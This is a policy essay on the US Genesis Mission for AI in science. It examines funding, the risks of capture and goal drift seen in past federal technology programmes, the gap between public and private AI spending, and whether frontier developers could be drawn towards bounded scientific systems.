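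The rest may come at the expense of other science. In July, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. If those reports are right, the mission has moved publicly funded scientists towards AI, which takes nothing away from frontier developers. Supporters of redirection instead want to move AI researchers towards public goals.

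The awards are also small compared with private spending on general systems. The $320 million for the platform and the $293 million for challenge teams total $613 million, about 0.6% of the $100 billion that IFP uses as a lower limit for industry's investment in new data centres.

### Too many goals, and a platform beside them

IFP supports the Genesis Mission but wants the department to choose a handful of goals. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, and IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, building the atomic bomb. With 26 goals, each gets less money and attention, and officials find it harder to explain to Congress what the country would gain. The list is also unsettled. The 2026 competition had 21 topics, of which 17 came from the original list and four were needs of the platform, such as cybersecurity and AI for scientific reasoning. The department's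 nuclear security agency handles the security challenges separately.

Politics helps explain the long list. The department has 17 national laboratories, each with its own specialities and supporters in Congress. If officials dropped the challenge on particle accelerators, a senator whose state has an accelerator might vote against the whole programme. IFP suggests letting every laboratory compete for the chosen goals and continuing existing grants, which would reduce the loss but not remove it.

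A long list also has advantages. Any of the 26 challenges can fail without the others failing, and officials can stop a small project after six months at little cost. Japan's planners put most of their money into one technology, and their experience supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' preference for many research goals. The case for fewer goals is strongest where success needs a large investment in one place, as a cheaper reactor probably does.

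The competition between the platform and the challenges matters more for redirecting AI. A team working on nuclear clean-up needs a model trained on one laboratory's records, while a platform for all of science needs common software, shared data formats and models that can help any researcher. The department has awarded more for the platform than it offered to the challenge teams.

According to the Department of Energy slides, the platform money supports two efforts. The first, the American Science Cloud, gives researchers a single way to reach computers, data and AI models, and includes software for running AI agents. The second is a group of teams that write reusable components for the challenge projects. Their subjects include agents, reasoning across several kinds of data, and "AI Self Improvement", a term the slides do not explain. None of these subjects is specific to one field of science,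 and advances in any of them could help general systems.

IFP wants the department to be selective here. It considers new scientific datasets a clear strength of the national laboratories, because few others have particle accelerators and similar equipment. But industry already leads in scientific AI models, so the department should ask what a new one would add. It could add openness, and in August the department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative. Open models are not necessarily narrower than closed ones, however.

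### What the funded projects build

The projects are more bounded than the programme. The table covers Prometheus and seven of the 12 large projects from October. The department describes most of them in only a sentence or two, so the last column is an estimate.

| Project | Aim | Likely kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC digital twin | Simulate one fusion device and improve its operation | Specialised |
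| RNA structures | Enlarge a database fivefold to train models | Specialised |
| Enzyme design | Predict and design working enzymes | Specialised |
| AXIS | Design better ways to extract rare-earth elements | Mostly specialised |
| MOAT-Core | Design and run particle accelerators | Specialised, with much autonomy |
| AXESS | Design chips for extreme cold and radiation | Mixed |
| MAESTRO | Map and manage underground heat reservoirs | General agents with specialised tools |
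| Prometheus | Speed up reactor design, licensing and construction | General agents with specialised tools |

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads the SPARC project. A digital twin is a computer model that imitates a particular piece of equipment. Engineers can test a setting on the twin to see whether the simulated device overheats before they use that setting on the real one. The work has a simulator, a measurable result and a fixed form, which are the three conditions under which specialised systems tend to do well.

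The RNA project, led by the University of California San Diego, most closely resembles the history of AlphaFold. RNA is a molecule that carries genetic instructions and does other work in cells, and like a protein it folds into shapes. The team wants to increase the number of known RNA structures fivefold. Others could then train models on them to help engineer hardier crops and useful microbes. Anyone can check progress by counting the structures. A general-purpose model could also learn from the collection, as the small experiment with protein quizzes suggests.

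MAESTRO, led by the University of California Irvine, is probably different because most of its planning would depend on a general-purpose model, although its goal, more geothermal energy, is bounded. Its full name describes a "multi-agent AI expert" for reasoning about what lies underground. Such systems usually divide the work among several copies of a general-purpose model. One copy might read drilling reports while another runs a simulation of the rock and a third compares the results.

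MOAT-Core is another example of how AI can be narrow but autonomous. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads the project, which aims to let AI run particle accelerators by itself. The system's knowledge would cover little except accelerators, but it would control expensive equipment without waiting for a person. Aguirre would presumably ask for a guarantee about how often it fails, even though it is nowhere near AGI.

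In five of these eight cases the department is mainly paying for a specialised system, which supports the premise that developers can pursue many public goals without more general models. But the count doesn't show where most of the money goes, because Prometheus received more than four times the average October award.

### What companies contribute

In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed more than $800 million to the mission, including computing, access to AI models, scientific expertise and some direct funding. Wilkinson reported that by November industry's pledges had reached $2.5 billion and the consortium that organises the partners had grown from about 40 organisations to around 70.

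A pledge of computing is hard to value. A company that offers $100 million of credits at its usual prices gives up less than $100 million if the chips would otherwise be idle, and it may gain customers who keep paying after the credits run out. In return, members of the consortium get access to the department's data, expertise and equipment, and this access may give them some influence over the mission's goals.

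These contributions don't require a frontier developer to do less work on general systems. It can sign an agreement, let scientists use its existing model and keep its research teams on their current work. Its engineers may well spend time helping a laboratory, but it can hire replacements if the work brings in business. The contributions look like an addition to its general work, or an acceleration of it if the developer uses what it learns to improve the model.

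The industry partners' offer of models could also influence the scientists. Every team that wins an award gets access to the partners' advanced models through the platform. A team that needs to sort 10,000 laboratory reports can spend months training a small specialised system, or send the reports to a general model at little or no cost to the team. Most teams would sensibly choose the general model. The offer therefore makes general models cheaper for the people whom a mission might have paid to build alternatives.

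Companies do take part in other ways. They make up 157 of the 342 institutions in the July projects, outnumbering universities. Many presumably bring knowledge of reactors, minerals or chips. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, was already trying to build a fusion power plant, so the award may speed up its work without changing the direction.

### "Super Intelligence" by order

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order applies to letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other papers that are not laws. Compton (2026) reported the same day, in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, that technology executives had signed a separate accord at the White House.

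In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The order defines "Super Intelligence" much more broadly. It uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, including a program that can only forecast rain.

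*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Agencies have applied it unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that half of the 12 large Genesis projects announced in October still had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor told state agencies to keep using the old term.

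The new name did not shape the projects, because proposals for large awards were due on May 19, more than four months before the order. The department described its projects as "AI-enabled" in July and the next group as advancing Super Intelligence in October, but scientists had proposed both groups in the same competition. The enzyme project would design enzymes under either name. The department's talk of harnessing Super Intelligence is therefore weak evidence that it has turned from bounded goals to open-ended generality. The platform, which dates from the original order of 2025, is better evidence of an interest in general systems.

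The name could still affect later projects. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence to Congress and to consider whether existing laws should change. A specialised model of a fusion device would qualify for any money set aside for SI if Congress kept the broad definition, but not if it adopted the industry's meaning. In that case, a laboratory that wanted the money would have a reason to propose something more general.

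## How missions are captured or lose their goal

The fourth premise in the argument for redirection is that a mission keeps its goal, but past missions often have not. Goal drift is any change in a programme's stated or actual aim after launch. For example, a new legal definition of Super Intelligence could change what the Genesis Mission funds without anyone announcing a new goal. Capture means that a programme comes to serve the firms or institutions it funds more than the public goal, sometimes while the official goal stays the same.

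### Four routes to capture

Firms can shape the choice of goal before a mission starts. Officials usually know less about a technology than the companies that sell it, so they ask those companies which problems are worth solving. The companies recommend problems that suit their products, and the mission pays for work they had already planned. The OECD calls this risk "mission capture". *Seven Reasons Why Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies Seldom Work in Practice* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) gives the example of Brazil's attempt to revive its shipbuilding industry, in which trade unions won extensive support for domestic suppliers that could not compete internationally.

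A contractor can also become the only qualified bidder. Suppose a company spends $30 million learning how a national laboratory's reactor data work. The next job would cost any company $100 million, but a rival would first have to spend $30 million to learn the same things. The first company can therefore charge almost $130 million and still win. Rivals eventually stop bidding, and the laboratory starts relying on its one supplier for advice on what to buy next. The Air Force's specified competitions may have produced a mild version of this, since winning one made a firm more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

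Legislators can turn a mission into a way of spending money in their districts. An agency that needs their votes spreads its sites and contracts across many districts, and the legislators whose districts benefit then defend the programme. Noll (2003) argues in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* that this makes a public project harder to stop than a private one, because politicians get the blame for lost jobs and failed investments.

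A programme can come to depend on its corporate partners even if they never lobby it. It accepts a company's computers or AI models because they are cheap and good. Its staff write software around them and stop maintaining alternatives. After a few years, the company's decisions about prices and products largely determine what the programme can do.

A change of government can divert a mission from its goal even if no firm has captured it. In May 2025 the Department of Energy cancelled 24 awards, worth $3.7 billion, for energy demonstration projects. The Biden administration had signed most of them between losing the election and leaving office. Resources for the Future's *Terminated Projects at the US Department of Energy Need Evidence* calculates that some would have cut carbon emissions for less than the estimated damage those emissions do. The firms lost money, whereas capture would have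 benefited them. Protecting a mission from the next government could prevent such cancellations, but it would also protect a mission that had already been captured.

### Six American programmes

The best-known study of these problems is *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and Banks, 1991). It examines six federal programmes meant to produce commercial technology: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, a breeder reactor (which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses), solar cells and synthetic fuels.

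In Michaud's interview *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen called four of the six programmes failures. Only the satellites had clearly repaid their cost, though she counted solar cells as a technical success. In her view, a research programme is a way to find out whether a technology will work, so one that produces nothing that sells has not necessarily failed. These four failed because officials carried on after the results turned out badly.

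The breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, is her main example of spending by district. Its supporters had expected fast growth in electricity use, a uranium shortage and a boom in ordinary reactors. By 1975 none of these looked likely, but the project continued another eight years, with subcontracts all over the country. As its costs rose, the government cut other breeder research.

Politics also ended programmes that were working. According to Noll, the government backed several competing approaches to satellites and solar cells, then cancelled both programmes too early when some of the firms began to lose. A long list of goals, like the Genesis Mission's, makes technical failure less damaging but also produces more disappointed firms.

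### The supersonic airliner

President Kennedy announced the airliner programme in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am disclosed that it had taken options on Concorde, the planned Anglo-French supersonic jet. The government would pay 75% of the cost, up to $750 million, and the manufacturers would pay the rest. *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976) explains that officials wanted the firms to share the cost partly as a test of their faith in the project. Within two weeks, four companies said they probably could not take part on those terms. The government later raised its own share to 90%, effectively relaxing the test that the firms had failed.

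At the end of 1966 officials chose a Boeing design with wings that swung back in flight and dropped Lockheed's, though some of them had wanted to keep both going. Less than two years later Boeing gave up on the swinging wings and proposed an aircraft much like Lockheed's. Its sonic boom would probably be 40% stronger than the first Boeing design's. The estimated price of each aircraft had already risen from $10-15 million to $37 million.

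President Nixon continued the programme in 1969 to preserve America's lead in aviation. Congress voted to end it in March 1971, but the House of Representatives briefly revived it in May, and legislators argued over whether it would cost more to stop or to finish a prototype. The programme had spent about $1 billion by the end. The private stake was supposed to show confidence in the aircraft, but it turned out to carry little risk. Congress then repaid Boeing and General Electric $85.3 million for their share of the costs. It also returned $58.5 million that airlines had put at risk, even though their contracts ruled out a refund for any reason.

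Fear of falling behind Concorde explains why the American supersonic airliner program survived better than spending in congressional districts does. The Genesis Mission also began with talk of a race, and a government that believes it is in a race may find it hard to accept bad news about its own project.

### Synthetic fuels

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after the second jump in oil prices in a decade, to help companies make oil and gas substitutes from coal and shale. By law, production had to reach the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Nobody had yet built a plant that could make 50,000 barrels a day, and Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels* points out that one would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The 1987 target required ten such plants, at a total cost of $35 billion to $45 billion.

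Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, and companies withdrew because synthetic fuel could no longer compete. But Congress kept the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's production target until late 1984 and the corporation itself until April 1986. By its fourth year the corporation had financed only two projects, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. The Department of Energy had also guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan for a plant in North Dakota that turned coal into gas. When the plant's private owners abandoned it, the department had to take it over and look for a buyer.

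The programme did much less damage than it might have, because Congress cancelled most of the planned $88 billion in spending. A Californian project that burned gas made from coal worked well. The government had guaranteed it a price, which cost nothing until the plant produced gas. Hans Landsberg, who wrote the assessment for Resources for the Future, thought that the corporation should have aimed to gather information rather than produce a set amount of fuel, and that closing it could prove unwise. A mission that promises ten AI-designed reactors by a fixed date could repeat the mistake of setting a production target.

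### Missions without profit and loss

A company that keeps misjudging its products loses money and eventually has to stop. In *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*, a volume of essays critical of missions, Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) argue that governments lack this feedback. One contributor, Randall Holcombe, distinguishes engineering, which solves a problem, from entrepreneurship, which has to create more value than it uses up. The Apollo programme succeeded as engineering, but he thinks nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded as a business.

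Without a test of value, a government can call almost any completed project a success. Sweden, which then had about 8 million people, set out to build a million homes in ten years and did so. Henrekson and colleagues report that the housing shortage continued because of strict rent control, and that many of the projects took little account of what residents wanted. A report published by the Swedish innovation agency still called the programme broadly successful.

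But profit is an incomplete test of a public programme. *The politics of commercial R&D programs* (1991), a chapter from the Cohen and Noll book, notes that public decisions should also count benefits to customers and to competitors who copy an invention, as well as harms such as pollution. A reactor programme could therefore lose money and still be worthwhile. In addition, all three detailed case studies in the Henrekson volume are of failed missions, so they show how missions fail but not how often.

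Two of those cases, on American homelessness and on foreign aid, concern problems that no single technology could solve. The editors cite the economist Richard Nelson, who argued that the mission approach suited Apollo and the Manhattan Project because each had a well-defined technical goal and could end once it met that goal. Building a reactor to a target cost resembles those projects more than reducing homelessness does. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to the Genesis Mission's aim of doubling scientific productivity than to its most narrowly defined challenges.

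### Mazzucato's answer

Mazzucato dismissed an earlier volume by some of the same critics as an attack on a straw man, and Henrekson and colleagues say the longer response she promised had not appeared. But her other work contains an answer. She rejects, for lack of evidence, the claim that officials mainly serve themselves, and she wants the state to become a more capable investor.

A capable investor would take a share of the gains. In 2010 the Department of Energy lent Tesla $465 million, around the time it backed Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt after receiving more than $500 million. The department held an option on about 3 million Tesla shares, but lost it when Tesla repaid the loan ahead of schedule in 2013. The option was worth roughly $250 million at that year's prices, nearly half of what Solyndra had received. Mazzucato argues that taxpayers covered Solyndra's failure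 and got too little from Tesla's success.

For AI, this remedy could work against redirection. A government that owned shares in a frontier developer would profit from sales of general-purpose models and so have a new reason not to restrain them. Royalties on a particular reactor tool would avoid this problem because they would pay only when that tool did well.

Mazzucato also wants governments to attach conditions to public money, for example on prices or on how firms reinvest their profits. American agencies have rarely done this for AI. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) reports a search of 40,514 announcements of civilian federal grants from 2009 to 2024. The search found 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use, but only nine grant programmes with review criteria or conditions specific to AI. In one case, public housing officials bought security cameras with a grant meant to reduce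 crime, then used facial recognition to track tenants and video to justify evictions. The agency that funded the grant could not object because its rules had not forbidden this. It banned automated surveillance in later grants, but agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun.

Her third remedy is for the state to build its own expertise. In *The Big Con* (2023), she and Rosie Collington argue that governments that hand work to consultants lose the ability to judge it. The supersonic airliner project supports her case for in-house expertise. NASA knew the most about high-speed flight but was busy with space, so the aviation regulator took charge. Bugos compared this to having the coast guard build a nuclear submarine. Expertise would also help a government resist one-sided advice from firms, although AI companies can easily outbid it for staff.

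### How much of AI research industry controls

In AI, expertise and equipment are already concentrated in companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) reported in *Science* that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004, compared with about 70% in 2020. Between 2000 and 2020, the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% to 38%.

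More recently, Stanford University's AI Index (2025) attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, although universities still produced the most highly cited papers. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Their data covered only about 10% to 20% of the world total, so the true share could differ.

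There is some evidence that companies have narrower research interests than other institutions. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Joel Klinger and colleagues, 2020) found that company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computation, and did less work on other methods and on applications such as health. Companies' large share of research does not prove that they have changed what others study, but if public scientists come to use the same tools, they may well drift towards the same questions.

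In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker warned that academics who depend on companies for computing power lose some of their independence. That year the AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society objected to plans for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing for American researchers, because it would probably rent its machines from the big cloud companies. The pilot, which opened in 2024, relied partly on donations. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI offered access to its models.

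A donation can tie a laboratory to a general-purpose model even after the donation ends. Suppose that using such a model costs $70,000 a year, and that a specialised system costs $150,000 to build and $10,000 a year to run. Over seven years, the general model would cost $490,000 and the specialised system $220,000. But if a company donates the first three years of use, a team with a three-year grant pays nothing for the general model and will choose it. When the donation ends, four more years of the general model would cost $280,000. Switching would cost $290,000, made up of $190,000 to build and run the specialised system and perhaps $100,000 to rewrite the team's software, so the team keeps the general model.

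If rewriting were easier, the team would leave. Many scientists would have no advanced AI without donations, and a good open model gives them an alternative. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how often donated credits have this effect.

### The four routes in the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission has some of the conditions for capture, but so far little sign of the result.

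| Route | Documented | Only possible so far |
|---|---|---|
| Firms shape the goals | One of the 26 challenges is to improve data centres, which AI companies need | That AI companies influenced the list |
| Contractors become the only bidders | Large projects must include a company | That rivals stop bidding in later rounds |
| Legislators spread the money | The 17 national laboratories work on different challenges | That Congress prevents officials from shortening the list |
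| Dependence on partners | Partners supply computing and AI models | That teams can no longer switch |

The best-documented influence on the mission's goals comes from government laboratories, whose existing projects supplied many of the challenges. This could be sensible, since the laboratories know their fields, but they also receive much of the money. IFP predicts that legislators would resist a shorter list but gives no example of one doing so. It also reports that the House subcommittee that funds the department left the proposed AI office out of its spending bill, so the long list has not guaranteed the mission support in Congress.

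Public missions rely on partners for equipment as well as donated credits. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the Department of Energy was planning two supercomputers with the chip maker AMD. Companies would supply the machines and the investment, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. This dependence would become capture if the department started choosing projects to suit its partners, but nobody has shown that it does.

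The mission could also drift from its goal after a change of government, since its 2035 deadline falls after two more presidential elections. IFP notes that the Biden administration planned its own AI-for-science programme at the department, called FASST, which never got past planning. Both parties evidently like the idea of AI in the national laboratories, but a new president could still keep the computers and replace the challenges.

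### Safeguards

End dates help most when they apply to money and projects. The law that created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation required it to close by 1997 but "in no event" before September 1992, so the dates protected a failing programme until Congress overrode them. The 2009 economic stimulus instead paid for energy demonstration projects in one go and set a date for completing them. Hart (2017), in *Across the "Second Valley of Death"*, studied 53 projects that began between 2009 and 2011 and found the Department of Energy better at ending weak ones than *The Technology Pork Barrel* would suggest. He concluded that distributing money by congressional district is not inevitable but remains a real danger for large projects.

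The department did not always stop bad projects in time. GAO, Congress's auditor, found mixed results from the department's $1.1 billion investment in carbon capture. It also found that the department had spent nearly $472 million on four coal projects that were never built, almost $300 million more than planned for that stage, because it did not follow its own cost controls. An end date limits how long a bad project can last, but someone still has to be willing to stop it earlier.

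Open tenders make it harder for one contractor to become indispensable, but only if rivals have a real chance of winning. In the reactor example, the laboratory could pay a second company $30 million to learn the laboratory's data. It would then save almost $30 million on each later contract, so the payment would be worthwhile from the second of these onwards. Publishing the data formats might achieve much the same for less. The Air Force's open competitions attracted younger and smaller firms, which is some evidence that entry rules matter. But for work that needs the most capable general-purpose models, an open tender may still attract only a few frontier developers.

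Publicly owned data and models let a programme change partners. The Protein Data Bank belonged to no single company, so many teams could build on it. A laboratory that runs an open model on its own machines is also protected from price rises. But anyone can train a general-purpose model on open data, so public ownership is better at preventing dependence on one partner than at preventing the development of general-purpose AI. IFP suggests systems that give each partner access to only some of the data, which would offer more control but make sharing slower.

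Independent evaluation is useful only if evaluators ask the right question. A chapter in Henrekson and colleagues' volume finds that agencies running innovation programmes describe their own work too favourably and ignore less positive evaluations. Noll describes a subtler problem, which is that when Congress asks for examples of commercial success, agencies have a reason to fund projects that firms would have paid for themselves. He cites a study of the federal small-business research programme in which winning firms cut their own research spending by about as much as they received. An evaluator of an AI mission would need to ask what each company would have done without the award, and the answer would have to affect the next payment. Outside advisers doubted the supersonic airliner's economics in 1963, but Congress did not end the project until eight years later.

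Public computing would reduce the need for donated credits. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Its users do not have to rent from a cloud company, though they still depend on Nvidia. IFP doubts that the American government can match industry's spending, and suggests that the Department of Energy may do better as a coordinator than as a leader. A bounded mission may not need to spend as much as industry, since a model of a single reactor takes far less computation than a frontier model. However, the European Union has promised time on its public supercomputers to a consortium building a general-purpose model. A government that wants its machines used for bounded goals has to write that into its access rules.

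## Whether frontier developers would follow

A mission can keep its goal and avoid capture but still leave AI on its present course, because frontier developers may ignore it. Whether it changes their plans depends mostly on money, and recent company filings make it fairly easy to compare public and private spending.

### Public and private spending

The Genesis Mission's platform awards and first competition total about $613 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, so the company takes in $613 million in a little over three days. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital investment of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta for the same quarter at more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the four companies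 spend $613 million in about six and a half hours.

| Spending or income | Amount ($ billion) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis platform and first competition | 0.6 | First year, some of it spread over three |
| Genesis pledges by about 15 federal agencies | Over 5 | Not stated |
| Anthropic's revenue | 17 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's operating costs | 17.5 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Investment by four cloud companies | Over 210 | Third quarter of 2026 |
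| The same companies' forecast | 720–740 | All of 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | 895 | Future years |

These amounts measure different things. Capital investment mostly buys buildings and chips, and Amazon's includes warehouses. Some of Anthropic's commitments will presumably pay for data centres that the cloud companies are building, so adding the rows would count some money twice. The American government also funds AI research outside the Genesis Mission. But no plausible correction would close the gap between public and private spending. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators called for at least $32 billion a year of civilian spending on AI, far more than Congress has provided. Even that would equal only about 4% of what the four companies expect to invest this year.

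A small change in one company's spending plans can exceed the Genesis Mission's entire $613 million budget. Between July and October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. That cut is about eight times the mission's budget. If the mission had moved its entire budget out of general systems, the effect would have been too small to see in these totals.

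### How much developers depend on government

A customer can have influence out of proportion to its research budget if a company relies on its orders. The contract at stake in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, while the company's annual revenue was then $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). In court filings in March 2026, Anthropic's head of public sector said the company expected more than half a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

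Half a billion dollars was about 3.6% of Anthropic's revenue in February. It would be 0.7% of the $68 billion Anthropic would take in if it kept up its third-quarter pace for a year. The comparison is rough because the forecast predates the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and because the public-sector business was also growing quickly. Anthropic had projected that this business would reach several billion dollars within five years. Still, the government's share of revenue has probably fallen since the spring.

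SpaceX, which merged with the frontier developer xAI in February 2026, looks like an exception. The American government accounted for 20.9% of its revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). Most of that presumably pays for rockets and satellites, since the company's AI business had total revenue of only $3.2 billion. SpaceX invested $12.7 billion in AI that year, more than in rockets and satellite internet combined, according to the investor Tunguz. As such a large customer, the government could in principle bargain over the company's AI research, though doing so would put its own launches at risk.

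OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish such figures.

### Applying the crowding-in estimate

In Moretti and colleagues' study of defence budgets, 10% more public research led to about 5.2% more private research in the same industry. Supporters of missions could apply this to AI in two ways, with results that differ by a factor of almost 1,000.

The study's estimate is implausible when applied as a percentage to the four cloud companies, which would not build several extra data centres just because the Department of Energy had funded a few more laboratories. If the government added 10%, or $61 million, to the $613 million, the estimate implies that the companies would raise their investment of about $730 billion by 5.2%, or $38 billion. That is $619 of private money for each public dollar. Even the bottom of the study's margin of error, about 1%, implies an extra $7 billion.

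The alternative is to apply a ratio in dollars, such as the 64 cents of private research per public dollar among American aerospace firms. At that rate, the $61 million would bring in $39 million of private research, which is what the four companies spend in about 25 minutes.

| Reading | Private response to $61 million | Per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the cloud companies' investment | $38 billion | $619 |
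| Percentage of Anthropic's annual operating costs | $3.6 billion | $59 |
| Dollar ratio from American aerospace | $39 million | $0.64 |

The percentage reading goes wrong because of the shape of the curve behind it. If private research R always rises by 0.52% when public research P rises by 1%, then:

R = k × P^0.52

where k is a constant that depends on the industry. When P is zero, R is zero as well, so the formula implies that AI companies would do no research at all without public funding. It also gives the first dollars an enormous effect. If the government had been spending $1 million on AI and raised it to $2 million, private investment would grow by a factor of 2^0.52, or 1.43, and the second million would have brought in about $317 billion. The curve may describe industries in which governments already pay for a good part of the research. It cannot describe one in which they pay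 for almost none.

The dollar ratio is believable, but it does not apply to AI either. Some of the firms in the study may have struggled to borrow, whereas Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

Both readings also treat AI as a single field. If they were right, public money for AI would bring in more private money for AI, most of which would go to general systems. A supporter of redirection would do better to apply the estimate to a narrow field such as reactor software. If the government spent $20 million a year there and firms spent $30 million, another $2 million of public money would bring in about $1.6 million of private money, or 78 cents per public dollar. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether firms would move the $1.6 million from work on general systems.

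### A developer's choice

Money matters less if the mission needs only a few people whom a developer cannot replace. Take one such team. Let g be the profit it would earn by improving a general model, b the profit from a bounded product such as reactor software, and m what the mission pays. While the team is away, rivals may pull ahead in general AI, and L is what that costs the developer. Moving the team pays if:

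b + m > g + L

Suppose, with invented figures, that g is $25 million, b is $10 million and L is $40 million. A mission payment of $20 million would make the bounded work worth $30 million, but moving the team to it would give up $65 million. The payment would have to exceed $55 million to make the move worthwhile. If the developer had no rivals, anything above $15 million would be enough.

L depends on what the rivals do, so a developer might move away from general work if it expected the others to do the same. The table shows the developer's profit in millions of dollars. A is what the developer would gain by staying in general work while its rival moved away.

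| | Rival stays in general work | Rival moves to bounded work |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays in general work | 25 | 25 + A |
| Developer moves to bounded work | −10 | 30 |

If A is below $5 million, each company does best by moving as long as the other does too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a credible promise is enough to get both companies to move. If A is $40 million, a company that breaks the agreement earns $65 million instead of $30 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company breaks the agreement whatever it expects the other to do, so only enforcement will make them keep it.

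Developers often say they would slow down if their rivals did. This is not enough to tell which game they are in, because a company that slows down alone loses $35 million in either game.

Even in an assurance game, promises have to be very reliable. When A is zero, moving is worthwhile for a developer only if the chance that all the others also move is above 87.5%. A developer with four rivals who decide independently would have to be about 97% sure that each one will move.

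The developer no longer has to choose if one general model can serve both purposes. If it can adapt its general model to the reactor work for $5 million and still collect the $20 million payment and the $10 million profit, staying in general work earns $50 million and keeps it in the race. A larger mission payment would not change this, since the developer could collect the extra money with its general model too.

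A mission would therefore shift effort away from general systems under fairly demanding conditions:

- The bounded work needs engineers or chips that the developer cannot replace.
- A general model that the developer is building anyway cannot do the work as well.
- The payment and the product's profit together exceed what the team would earn in general work.
- Rivals move too, or something stops them from gaining much by staying.

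A developer that has fallen behind meets these conditions most easily, because its general models earn less and it has no lead to protect. A mission might well persuade the fifth-best developer to specialise. This would redirect that developer's work, but the leading companies would have one fewer competitor.

### Science and chatbots at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has done more for bounded science than any other frontier developer, so if success at bounded goals drew a company away from generality, the effect should show there.

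DeepMind had solved most of the problem of predicting protein structures by the end of 2020. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined laboratory released Gemini that December. The laboratory kept publishing specialised systems, including AlphaFold 3 and GenCast in 2024 and AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, in 2025. Its parent company also became one of the largest investors in AI infrastructure. Google forecasts spending of between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald.

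Some of the newer scientific work uses the general models. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that searches for better algorithms, uses Gemini to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and keeps the best. Improvements to Gemini can also improve AlphaEvolve, so developing general models and doing this scientific work are complements.

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told the Guardian in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more things like AlphaFold. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made that difficult. His remark fits the choice set out above, since a company led by someone who preferred bounded science still put its largest effort into general models once a rival had shown what they could earn. This is only his own account, given afterwards. No government had offered DeepMind a mission, so its history shows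 how strongly general AI attracts a developer but not whether a large public programme could have overcome that attraction.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary.

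The accord shows that a government can get fierce competitors to sign the same agreement. But the reported terms cover how companies check their systems, while a mission to redirect AI would have to change which systems they build. A company could meet every term and still train a larger general model. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant.

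Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, saw it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws, which leaves room for stricter rules.

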